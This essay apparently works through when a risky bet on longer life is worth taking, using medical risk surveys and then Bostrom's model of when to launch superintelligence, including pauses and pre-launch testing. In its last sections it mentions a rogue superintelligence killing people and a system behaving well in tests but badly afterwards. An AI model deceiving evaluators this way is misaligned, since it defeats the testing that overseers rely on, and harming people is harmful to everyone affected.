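A different view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup," puts the limit much earlier. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much past that age adds little because the person has already had a full life.

This comes closer than anything else so far to justifying refusal. Take a 30-year-old and count only the years before 70. Because some people die young, suppose this person can expect 37 of those 40 years without the pill, and a little over 39 with it, at a young adult's death rate. The break-even risk is then about 6 percent, which barely justifies taking the pill, so even a small doubt would be enough reason to refuse. The pill would be attractive again if it also made the years before 70 better, and Bostrom notes that better lives remain an important part of the prize on this view.

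But he rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of friends and independence. Without those troubles, it is hard to see why a healthy person should stop valuing life on a particular birthday. He adds that even people who have all of them want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

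That is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little. But it concerns a single year, and a person may want the next year very much at 80, and again at 81, without wishing at 30 for another thousand years. It is hard to say which of these attitudes should count when a 30-year-old decides about the pill, and we can't settle it by asking 80-year-olds.

### What refusing the pill commits a person to

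Someone who accepts expected utility and refuses the pill purely on their own account must think that 1,400 healthy years are worth at most about 5 percent more than an ordinary life. If they have 40 years left, 5 percent is the value of two average years, so the 1,360 extra years together can be worth no more to them than that. People who would refuse the pill even if it carried no risk do believe something like this, as do people with a very high discount rate and perhaps those who think a life is complete at 70. Anyone else who refuses needs another reason.

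People who refuse these bets can reject expected utility, but they then need another rule that gives sensible answers in other cases. Prospect theory's probability weights don't justify refusing, because the long life offered as a prize is still worth the risk under them. A fixed limit would justify it, such as never accepting more than a 1 percent chance of dying at one time. But that limit would also forbid a heart operation with a 2 percent death rate that would give the patient another 30 years, and most people would want that patient to have it.

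Care for dependents is a better reason, and it was Caplan's main one. Suppose the harm to a person's family if the pill kills them is d times as bad as the loss of their own remaining life. A pill that adds 20 years to 40 makes life 1.5 times as good, so it breaks even when 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × d = 1, which gives d = 8.5. Discounting later years at 3 percent lowers d to 2.4, and a parent of small children might well put the harm that high. For 1,400 years at the same discount rate, d is 14, so a parent who refuses is counting the family's grief and lost income as worse than 14 of their own deaths.

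Finally, they may doubt that the pill works. Suppose it certainly carries the 5 percent risk of death but has only some chance of working, and otherwise adds no years. For someone with 40 years left, a pill that would add 20 needs at least a 10.5 percent chance of working to be worth taking, if all years count equally. Someone who has seen many anti-ageing products fail can reasonably put the chance lower than that, and turn the pill down while wanting very much to live to 100.

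## The risks people accept in medicine

Some patients face a real bet with the same structure as the pill. A transplant may cure them of a lifelong disease, but it kills some recipients. Smallpox inoculation was an early example. Modern researchers have also asked patients how much risk they would take for a cure, which gives a break-even risk without estimating U.

### How researchers find a patient's limit

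In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness and taking a treatment that either cures it or kills them. According to *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer usually begins with a treatment that always succeeds. The interviewer then lowers the chance of success step by step until the person would rather live with the illness. Someone who accepts the treatment at a 90 percent chance of success but refuses it at 85 percent has a break-even risk of death between 10 and 15 percent. If that risk is exactly 10 percent, the person considers life after a cure 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as good as life with the illness.

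The questionnaire in *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* called death "failure", a common practice that probably makes the risk sound milder and may affect the answers. Patients could also accept a treatment with no chance of success, and the researchers took acceptance to mean that they rated their condition as worse than death.

The other common method is the *discrete-choice experiment*. Respondents see two imaginary treatments that differ in features such as the chance of a cure and the risk of death, and they choose one or neither. From many such choices, researchers estimate a weight for each feature. Suppose each percentage point of cure chance adds 1 to a treatment's score and each point of death risk subtracts 4. A treatment with a 40 percent chance of a cure then breaks even at a death risk of 10 percent. Researchers call this break-even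 risk the *maximum acceptable risk*. The same weights give the lowest chance of a cure that people would accept at a given risk.

### A cure for sickle cell disease

Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder that deforms red blood cells. It causes attacks of severe pain and can destroy organs, and Americans with it live about 60 years on average. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease by replacing the cells that make blood, but it can also kill the patient or cause graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body.

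Kodish and colleagues (1991), in *Bone Marrow Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease*, used a standard gamble with 67 parents of children with the disease. They first described a transplant with no risk of death, then raised the risk in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers estimated the real risk at the time to be 15 percent. Twenty-five parents would have accepted at least that much risk for their child, including eight who would have accepted 50 percent or more. Thirty-one would have accepted no risk of death.

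Lifespan alone gives a rough idea of what risk is reasonable. If a cure raises a child's lifespan from 60 years to 79, about the American average, the break-even risk is 1 − 60/79, or 24 percent. But the extra years all come after 60, and at a discount rate of 3 percent the break-even risk falls to 8 percent. Counting relief from pain would raise both numbers. So reasonable parents could disagree about a 15 percent risk just because they value late years differently. It is harder to explain why almost half refused even 5 percent. Parents may feel more responsible for a death from an operation they agreed to than for a death from the disease.

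Later researchers asked adult patients similar questions in *Allogeneic stem cell transplantation for sickle cell disease* (Van Besien and colleagues, 2001) and *A survey on patient perception of reduced-intensity transplantation in adults* (Chakrabarti and Bareford, 2007). *Current Attitudes of Parents and Patients towards Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (Dioguardi, Meier and Kamani, 2013) surveyed parents, as earlier work had, and added teenagers with the disease.

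| Survey | Who answered | Would accept no risk of death | Would accept more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodish and colleagues | 67 parents | 46% | 37% accept 15% or more, 12% accept 50% or more |
| Van Besien and colleagues | 100 adults | 37% | 15% accept more than 35% |
| Chakrabarti and Bareford | 30 adults | not given | 62% accept more than 10% |
| Dioguardi and colleagues | 89 parents and teenagers | 22% (no risk of death or graft-versus-host disease) | 72% accept 5% or more |

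The samples are small and come from a few clinics, but a large minority refuses any risk, and some people would accept a higher risk of death than the one in six of Russian roulette.

Kodish, Van Besien and Dioguardi and their colleagues all found that the severity of the disease made no difference to patients' answers, even though the sickest should have the most to gain. Van Besien's team also asked the patients' doctors and nurses what risk they would recommend, and their recommendations did not match what the patients would accept.

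Some people fear a bad life after treatment more than death. In Chakrabarti and Bareford's survey, 80 percent would not accept chronic graft-versus-host disease and only half would accept infertility. Of the 25 parents who accepted a 15 percent risk of death in 1991, only nine would accept an added 15 percent risk of graft-versus-host disease. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes every survivor collects the whole prize. With real treatments, U has to be an average over all survivors, including those the treatment leaves worse off.

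Gene therapy edits a patient's own cells, which avoids the problem of a donor's immune system. *Preferences for potential benefits and risks for gene therapy* describes a choice experiment with 174 adults who had sickle cell disease and 109 parents of children who had it. Their answers depended heavily on severity. The American Society of Hematology's *Individuals with Severe Sickle Cell Disease Express High Risk Tolerance* (2023) reports that adults with mild symptoms wanted about a 67 percent chance of losing them before accepting a death risk of 10 percent or more. Adults with moderate symptoms wanted only a 34 percent chance at a 10 percent risk. Parents wanted about 8 percent. When people with milder disease imagined it had become worse, the chance of success they demanded fell by more than half.

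One pair of numbers is odd, however. When the death risk tripled to 30 percent, adults with moderate symptoms raised their demand only from 34 to 37 percent. Suppose a successful treatment makes life U times as good and an unsuccessful one leaves survivors as they were. With a death risk p and a chance of success e, the treatment breaks even when

(1 − p) × (1 + e × (U − 1)) = 1

The answers imply that a cure makes life a third better when the risk is 10 percent, but more than twice as good when the risk is 30 percent. Anyone who thinks a cure would make life a third better should refuse a 30 percent risk even if the cure is certain. The treatments could also lengthen life, which complicates the comparison. But people probably treated 10 and 30 percent as "risky" and "riskier", much as people in surveys about safety aren't willing to pay twice as much for twice the protection.

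Parents now have to make this decision for very young children. In July 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the gene therapy Casgevy for patients as young as two who have repeated pain crises. Johnson, Sharma and colleagues (2024) warned in *Listening to patients and parents with sickle cell disease* that the total risks of gene therapy may outweigh the benefits people perceive.

### A cure for HIV

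Modern drugs let most people with HIV live almost as long as anyone else, so their position is closer to a healthy person's than a cancer patient's is. In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) surveyed 200 patients in Boston, average age 52. They described a treatment that kills some people and cures the rest, and asked whether patients would take it at a death risk of 1 in 100 and at 99 in 100. They then asked for the highest risk each would accept. Of the 179 who answered this last question, 18 percent would accept no risk, the median answer was a 10 percent risk, and 26 percent would accept a risk above 50 percent.

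The median fits what the patients expected to gain. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is the best health for their age, they expected to be at 77.7 in five years on their current drugs and at 89.1 if cured. The break-even risk is 1 − 77.7/89.1, or 13 percent.

Individual answers fit much less well. Patients who expected a larger improvement did not accept a larger risk. Someone with a score of 78 can gain at most 22 points, which never justifies a risk above 22 percent, yet a quarter of patients would accept more than 50 percent. A wish to escape stigma does not seem to explain this, since the third of patients who felt very or extremely stigmatized accepted no more risk than the others. In the full statistical analysis, people accepted more risk if they had a job, were better off, or expected serious side effects from their drugs.

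Stranger still, 26 percent of respondents said they would probably or definitely take the treatment at a 99 percent risk of death, which is worthwhile only if a cure makes life at least 100 times as good. About 7 percent gave 100 percent as the highest risk they would accept, though no one would survive to benefit from the cure.

Kratka, Ubel and colleagues (2019), in *HIV Cure Research*, put similar questions to 22 other patients and interviewed them about their answers. Six would accept a 99 or 100 percent risk of death. One of them pictured going on the news afterwards to talk about being cured, according to aidsmap's *I'm prepared to die to be cured of HIV*. Most of the others understood that they would die, but imagined dying in research that would cure other people. Some thought of it this way even when the interviewer had described a treatment that already existed. One would volunteer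 to die if 99 others could be cured. Accepting death for this reason is closer to playing Russian roulette for the sake of malaria victims than to taking the pill.

People gave far more cautious answers to a different question. Fridman, Eyal and colleagues (2024) asked 296 people with HIV how much of their life they would give up to be cured (*Willingness to trade-off years of life for an HIV cure*). The median answer was 61 days, and 21 percent would not give up a single day. For someone with about 30 years left, 61 days is about half a percent of their remaining life, while a 10 percent risk of death takes away three years on average.

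The gap is surprising because people are usually more cautious about gambling with death than about giving up years. Those years also come from the end of life, so anyone who values later years less should give up more of them. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Fridman's team first asked people to give up one day, then a week, then a month, and stopped at the first refusal. Murray's team mentioned chances of 1 and 99 in 100 just before asking its question. Fridman's team also found that people would give up 77 percent more time if they first answered questions about their quality of life.

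Specific descriptions also seem to make people more careful. In *Differences in HIV cure clinical trial preferences*, a French choice experiment with 195 patients and 160 doctors, the risk of severe side effects influenced choices more than any other feature of a trial. The HIV surveys are decent evidence that many people would accept some risk for a cure, but the median of 10 percent could easily have been 1 percent with different questions.

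### What patients do when the risk is real

Patients with blood cancers accept transplants that kill 5 to 20 percent of recipients within two years. According to *Combined Bone Marrow and Kidney Transplantation for the Induction of Specific Tolerance*, doctors often quote a 20 to 30 percent chance of long-term survival without the disease. Suppose a patient with a year to live has a 25 percent chance of gaining 30 years from a transplant and otherwise dies at once. The transplant gives 7.5 years on average, compared with one year without it. By that measure it would still be worth having if the chance were only 4 percent, which gives an average of 1.2 years.

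According to the same article, doctors do not accept early deaths after a kidney transplant, because those patients can stay on dialysis. Dialysis raises D, the value of declining, in the formula 1 − D/U.

Surveys of sickle cell patients don't cover the point at which a family has a donor and a date for the operation. According to *Assessment of Patient and Caregiver Attitudes and Approaches to Decision-Making*, some families decline a transplant even when the child has a matched donor and is sick enough to need regular transfusions. But *Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation for Adults with Sickle Cell Disease* describes a clinic where 52 of 61 referred adults wanted to have the tests for a transplant. These adults had already agreed to a referral, so they were more likely than most patients to say yes, and they could still back out after the tests.

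Transplant results for adults have improved. NHS England's *CPAG Summary Report for Clinical Panel* cites a study in which 81 percent of patients aged 16 and over were alive five years after a transplant. BMT CTN's *Half-matched transplant helps adults with sickle cell disease* (2025) reports a newer trial of half-matched donors in which about 90 percent of patients were alive and free of the disease after two years. Two patients in that trial died, one of sickle cell disease before the transplant and one of COVID-19 about two years after it.

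*Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease* notes that patients and caregivers do not regret their decision after a successful transplant, even when the patient has chronic graft-versus-host disease. This is good evidence that the prize is worth having, but little evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, because the patients who died cannot be asked.

### Early cancer trials

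Phase 1 trials test a new drug in people for the first time, mainly to find a safe dose. In cancer research, the volunteers are usually patients who have run out of standard treatments. The risks they take appear to be very high. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* reports that 17.4 percent of 414 patients died within 90 days of joining a trial, and that the median survival was 10.1 months.

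However, the cancer causes most such deaths. *Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults* covers 258 enrollments in early trials, after which 121 patients died. The disease killed 114 of them, and the drugs killed two, or about 0.8 percent of enrollments. If adults run a similar risk and have ten months to live, the drug shortens their lives by an average of two or three days.

The benefit is also modest. *Risk and benefit for umbrella trials in oncology* pools trials that match patients with drugs according to the features of their tumors. Of 1,147 patients, 17.7 percent had a response, meaning their tumors shrank substantially or disappeared, and median survival was 7.1 months. Children did somewhat better in *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, where 25 percent of 242 treatments produced a response (28 percent in a child's first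 trial and 9 percent in later ones). A response is much less than a cure, because many tumors grow back.

Patients may overestimate the prize. Bioethicists use the term *therapeutic misconception* for the mistake of thinking that a trial's purpose is to help the people in it. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes the traditional design, in which doctors give the lowest dose to three patients, watch them for side effects, and then give a higher dose to the next three, continuing until the drug becomes too toxic. Many of the early patients therefore receive a dose that is too low to work. A patient who thinks the drug has a 50 percent chance of working, when the real chance is below 20 percent, looks more willing to risk death than they are.

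A person with little time left has less to lose, so accepting more risk can be rational. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71 percent of people with HIV said they would join probably high-risk research on a cure if they had less than six months to live. So did 41 percent of people without HIV, who would gain nothing from a cure themselves. Desperation can also distort a patient's beliefs. In *Perspectives of the Friedreich ataxia community on gene therapy clinical trials*, people affected by this progressive nerve disease wanted gene therapy urgently whatever its side effects, and they had high hopes for it although nobody had yet tried it in humans.

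### Donors and healthy volunteers

Living kidney donors accept a risk of death for someone else's benefit. *One size does not fit all* describes a US study of more than 80,000 operations between 1994 and 2009, in which 3.1 donors in 10,000 died within 90 days. Removing a gallbladder kills 18 patients in 10,000, and removing a kidney from someone who is ill kills 260 in 10,000. *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* cites a newer analysis of 164,593 donations, in which fewer than one donor in 10,000 died, a risk of under 100 micromorts. A healthy young adult's risk of dying from any cause reaches 100 micromorts in less than two months.

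*Increasing the Supply of Kidneys for Transplantation* compares the risk of donating a kidney to that of liposuction and argues that the public, regulators and doctors in every country have found it acceptable. Liver donors run a larger risk. *Three Decades of Living Liver Donor Outcomes* reports earlier estimates of a 0.1 to 0.5 percent chance of death. The higher figure matches an American logger's risk of dying on the job over four or five years.

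Most new drugs other than cancer drugs are first tested on healthy volunteers, who get paid but gain no medical benefit. Deaths are too rare for a single study to measure the risk. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 trials by the drug company Bayer, but these included only 496 men. In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reviewed 394 of Pfizer's early trials, in which 11,028 participants received a drug and none died. The true risk is therefore probably below 0.03 percent, but it isn't zero. In January 2016 a healthy man died in Rennes, France, after taking repeated doses of an experimental drug.

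Ethics boards usually have no fixed limit on the risk they will allow. American federal rules set no numerical ceiling for healthy adults, but they require a board to find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors running them are also subjects. The bioethicist David Resnik has proposed a ceiling of a 1 percent chance of serious harm. Because serious harm includes permanent disability and severe illness as well as death, the allowed risk of death would usually be well below 1 percent.

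In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. They normally choose infections that pass without lasting harm or that doctors can treat. In 2021 researchers in London infected volunteers with the coronavirus, accepting only healthy people aged 18 to 29, for whom the disease is rarely fatal. Supporters of such trials had compared the risk to that of donating a kidney.

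These low figures reflect what boards and surgeons permit. No hospital offers a healthy person an operation with a 5 percent death risk for a stranger's benefit, so nobody can count how many people would agree to one. In *Well, It's the Risk of the Unknown… Right?*, three of 12 people with HIV put no upper limit on the risk they would take in research on a cure. A researcher in the same study thought that no risk might be too great for a very ill patient, but did not think the same of a healthy patient whose drugs were working.

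| Who takes the risk | What happens if they decline | Death risk that doctors or boards allow |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers in early drug trials | They stay healthy | Probably below 0.03% |
| Kidney donors | They stay healthy, but the recipient needs another donor or dialysis | Below 0.01% in recent years |
| Liver donors | They stay healthy, but the recipient may die | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Young cancer patients in early trials | Most die of the disease | About 0.8% from the drug |
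| Blood cancer patients who have transplants | Many die of the disease | 5% to 20% within two years |

The acceptable risk rises steeply as the alternative gets worse. Surveys across different illnesses show this pattern, though severity often made no difference among people with sickle cell disease. *Different diseases, different needs* asked people with inherited metabolic diseases what risk of mild side effects they would accept from gene therapy. Only 13 percent of people with type 1 Gaucher disease, which existing drugs treat well, always chose gene therapy. Among men with Fabry disease, which can destroy the heart and kidneys, 71 percent did, though the survey included only 17 of them.

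### Which of them the pill resembles

An ethics board would see a healthy 40-year-old who wants to take the pill as similar to a kidney donor, and the pill's 5 percent risk of death is more than 500 times a recent donor's. But limits for donors and volunteers protect people who take a risk mainly for someone else's benefit. A person who takes the pill gets the prize themselves, just as a patient gets the benefit of treatment. So although the limits are good evidence of what doctors may ask of healthy people, they are poor evidence of what a healthy person should accept for their own sake.

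The healthy person will also die without treatment, only later. We can compare the pill with a cure for sickle cell disease by counting only years of life. A 30-year-old patient who would otherwise die at 60 and could live to 80 if cured has a break-even risk of 1 − 30/50, or 40 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it is 24 percent. A healthy person who is sure of 40 more years and could have 1,400 with the pill has a break-even risk of 97 percent, or 30 percent at the same discount rate. So even after heavy discounting, the healthy person loses slightly more to ageing than the patient loses to the disease, though the cure would also end the patient's pain.

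Most people, however, treat an ordinary lifespan as the normal state, so they see a cure for sickle cell disease as restoring something the patient has lost and the pill as adding something extra. This may explain why more than 60 percent of sickle cell patients in one survey would accept a death risk above 10 percent, while only 38 percent of Americans in the Pew survey even wanted a treatment that would let them live to 120.

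The distinction is hard to defend as a rule about risk. Children with progeria, a rare genetic disease resembling very rapid ageing, usually die in their teens. Few people would criticize parents who accepted a 5 percent risk of death for their child so that the child could live to 80. If everyone else lived for 1,400 years, a person who aged and died at 80 would seem just as ill and would have as good a reason to take the risk. The extra years would be worth the same to that person whether or not the neighbors also had them. Someone could object that living alongside people of their own generation is a large part of what makes years good, but that objection is about how much U is worth, and it fails if their friends also take the pill.

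Urgency is a better reason to treat the two cases differently. A leukemia patient who refuses a transplant may die within months, but a healthy 40-year-old who refuses the pill probably loses nothing for decades. That difference shrinks with age. A fairly healthy 85-year-old with about six years left is already in a position close to the patient's, and would lose less than four months on average by accepting a 5 percent risk.

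## Taking the bet now, later or more than once

A healthy 40-year-old who refuses the pill today can usually take it next year, when it may be safer. So far we have assumed that declining means giving up the prize for good. If the person can wait, declining is worth more, so D rises in the formula 1 − D/U and the acceptable risk falls, often by a lot.

### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is in no particular danger. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation concentrates the danger in one day and offers survivors many years of better health. Yudkowsky and Soares named their book for the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence,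 and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

His comparison holds up to a point. A patient with six months left who could live ten years has a break-even risk of 95 percent, close to the 97 percent he calculates for superintelligence. But a 40-year-old in a rich country has only about a 1 in 650 chance of dying within a year, so only the patient has to accept the risk now.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, but they want people to take the time to do it properly. Meanwhile, gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks could help the sick. They add that a rogue superintelligence would kill the people the rush was meant to save. They compare rushing to jumping off a cliff because you feel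 ill at high altitude, instead of looking for another way down the mountain.

Bostrom agrees with some of this. Most of his paper is about when to launch, and in the comments under it he accepts that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. But he doesn't expect much progress in either soon. He thinks there is a decent chance that brain preservation already works, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and longevity medicine has moved slowly. Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than most people, still reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent.

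### When to stop waiting

Suppose the pill's death risk p falls at a rate r each year, and a person's annual death rate is m0 before taking it and m1 afterwards. This example uses Bostrom's values of 2.5 percent for m0 (an average of 40 years left) and 1/1,400 for m1, with p starting at 5 percent and r at 10 percent.

Waiting a year gains this person about 8 years on average, 1 from living through that year and 7 from the pill's risk dropping by about half a percentage point (0.005 × 1,400). But they also have a 2.5 percent chance of dying before they take the pill and losing a 95 percent chance of 1,400 years, which is an average loss of 33 years. So this person should take the pill today.

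In general, waiting pays as long as

1 + (r × p)/m1 > m0 × (1 − p)/m1

and rearranging this gives the waiting rule: take the pill once its risk is below

(m0 − m1)/(r + m0)

Bostrom gets the same result in an appendix by finding the launch date that gives the most years of life on average. With the values above, the threshold is about 19 percent. That is higher than the revolver's 16.7 percent risk of death, so this person should play today for the same prize rather than wait for a slightly safer gun.

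The rule also shows how fast a pill's risk has to fall to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk is 5 percent, r has to be above 46 percent. Since r is a continuously compounded rate, this means the risk has to fall by more than about 37 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent, it has to fall by about 70 percent a year.

The size of the prize matters much less when the person can wait. A pill that gave eternal life would raise the threshold only from 19 to 20 percent. A pill that added 20 years would lower it to 7 percent, although the same pill is worth a 33 percent risk to someone who can't wait. The decision depends mostly on whether the pill gets safer faster than the person runs out of time.

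Someone offered a pill with a 50 percent risk therefore has a good reason to wait. Taking it today gives 700 years on average, far more than 40. But waiting about nine and a half years, until the risk falls to 19 percent, gives about 900, even after allowing for a 21 percent chance of dying in the meantime.

Discounting the future adds the discount rate to the bottom of the fraction, so a 3 percent rate lowers the threshold from 19 to 16 percent. Impatient people should therefore wait longer, because the danger is immediate and most of the reward comes later. The effect reverses if life after the bet is also much better. Bostrom's tables include a launch with a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life gets no better, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as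 good.

### Almost nobody has a death rate of 2.5 percent

The weak point of the rule is m0. Healthy people in their early twenties already have the death rate the pill would give them, so their threshold is zero. They should wait as long as the pill is getting any safer.

The rule also works at other ages, with the person's current death rate in place of m0. This is because the death rate rises with age while the pill's risk falls, so once taking the pill is better than waiting, it stays better. The table uses a death rate of 0.07 percent at age 20 and 0.1 percent at 35, doubling every eight years after that, which is roughly right for rich countries.

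| Age | Death rate this year | Take the pill now if its risk is below (r = 10%) | Yearly fall in risk that makes a 5% pill worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0% | any fall |
| 40 | 0.15% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0.9% | 7% | 14% |
| 70 | 2.1% | 17% | 32% |
| 80 | 4.9% | 33% | 60% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 19% | 37% |

On these figures, the death rate reaches 2.5 percent at age 72. A 40-year-old offered the 5 percent pill should wait about eight years, until its risk falls to a little over 2 percent. The chance of dying in those eight years is about 1.8 percent, so the total risk is about 4 percent instead of 5. For an 80-year-old, the chance of dying during even a one-year wait is almost as large as the pill's risk.

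Real drugs also get safer partly because other people take them first and doctors learn from what goes wrong. If everyone waited, r would be close to zero. A pill mostly avoids this problem, because the old and the sick have good reason to go first and the young have good reason to wait. A superintelligence has only one launch date for everybody, so the interests of the old and the young conflict.

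The same problem affects Bostrom's results for the whole population. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the 8.3 billion alive, which is less than a third of the 2.5 percent he assumes. With the lower rate, the threshold for everyone together is about 6 percent instead of 19. For a launch with a 50 percent risk that falls at 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from about nine years to more than 15, by a rough projection of how today's population will age. His constant rate overstates the deaths from waiting at the start and understates them later, and the start matters most for a decision about the next few years.

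### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom's main model takes the *person-affecting view*, which counts only what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway. It assumes a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good after a successful launch, and a γ of 0.26. The table gives the best waiting time, with the risk remaining at launch in brackets.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
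|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now (5%) | now (20%) | now (50%) | never | never |
| 1% | now (5%) | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (48%) | 32 years (58%) | 50 years (60%) |
| 10% | now (5%) | 1.1 years (18%) | 8.4 years (21%) | 12.5 years (21%) | 14.4 years (22%) |
| 50% | 4 months (4%) | 2.3 years (4%) | 3.6 years (4%) | 4.2 years (4%) | 4.5 years (4%) |
| 90% | 7 months (1%) | 1.2 years (1%) | 1.6 years (1%) | 1.8 years (1%) | 1.9 years (1%) |

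Most of these waits last between a few months and a few years. The long ones occur only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but steady. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

Even when waiting lowers the risk, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 percent or more and falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 21 percent, which is higher than the risk from one bullet in six chambers. If it starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, they should wait 32 years and launch when it is still above 50 percent.

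Never launching is best when the risk is 80 percent or more and doesn't fall. If life after launch is no better than before, never launching is also best at a constant risk of 50 percent. Some very long waits are effectively the same as never launching. When the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 294 years, and at a death rate of 2.5 percent a year only about one person in 1,600 would live to see the launch.

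Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain, which puts them in the last column. If they also expect slow progress on safety, Bostrom's own model implies a wait of about half a century. Much of their dispute with him is therefore about the odds and r, and much less of it is about whether a long life is worth a gamble.

Nobody has a good measurement of r for AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, safety research removes 8.3 percent of the later danger each month, or about 65 percent a year. At that rate, the waiting rule would justify a delay of about nine months even for a launch risk of 5 percent. But the modelers chose the rate to match an assumed outcome, so it is a guess, like Bostrom's.

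Small changes in what people care about also make the best wait much longer. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran his simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. The reader also found an error in the original table, where a wait of 14.3 years should be 31.4.

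### A pause just before the end

So far r has been constant. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The first 1.3 years cut the risk almost in half, and the next five cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter.

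The best pause usually lasts until the end of one of these stages. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years for a 20 or 50 percent risk, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80 percent or more.

If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, Bostrom finds that they should often hurry, then pause before launching it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take 20 years to arrive, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until then. He finds that people should build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 18.7 years ahead of schedule.

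This advice assumes that a pause adds little risk beyond the usual deaths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes some of the danger to making a system more capable and the rest to having it at all, and a pause removes only the first part. A laboratory that developed at full speed and stopped at the end would still run a risk of more than 40 percent in the first month. That figure follows from an assumed 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed, so nobody should take it literally. But a late pause is a good idea only if people can keep a nearly finished system under control while they study it. Bostrom accepts that nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. He counts this as a reason to keep the pause short, though it could equally be a reason to pause earlier.

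Pauses can also go wrong in practice. Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too early will discredit later ones, that work will move to less careful developers, and that computing power will pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends. He thinks a temporary ban could also become permanent, because a body with enough control over AI could keep putting off the launch, the way people put off a cold swim by deciding that the next minute would be better. He is most comfortable with a developer pausing only for as long as its own lead lasts, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that these leads are only a few months long.

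### Testing before launch

With a fixed waiting time, people can't act on what they learn while they wait. In another version of the model, the risk is unknown at first and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent risk fails 95 percent of the time.

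Such a test is crude but still very informative. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, one pass lowers the average risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a second pass lowers it to about 12 percent. A failure on the first test raises it from 50 to about 80 percent.

People who can respond to test results should launch early when a system keeps passing and hold back when it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk, because some of the delay added little safety. The overall gain is small, at most 3.6 percent, partly because he assumes weak tests. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on a bad result. He also assumes that a system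 can't behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

### Humanity's death rate instead of a person's

In 2021 Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites. It compares the risk that humanity dies out while waiting for superintelligence with the risk of the launch itself. The model counts only the survival of the species and assumes that a successful launch permanently ends the danger. The threshold is then m/(r + m), which is the waiting rule with m1 = 0 and with m as humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's death rate.

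If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is about 1 percent. A person with a 2.5 percent yearly risk of death should launch at 19 or 20 percent. Someone who cares only about people now alive will accept a launch risk about 20 times as high because people die much faster than species go extinct. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 percent, humanity's threshold would be 9 percent.

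In Binder's model, it is also always best to take the bet at some point. The years before extinction count for nothing, so if extinction is otherwise certain in the long run, even a tiny chance of escape is better than none. Bostrom counts those years, so a bad enough gamble can be worse than living out an ordinary life.

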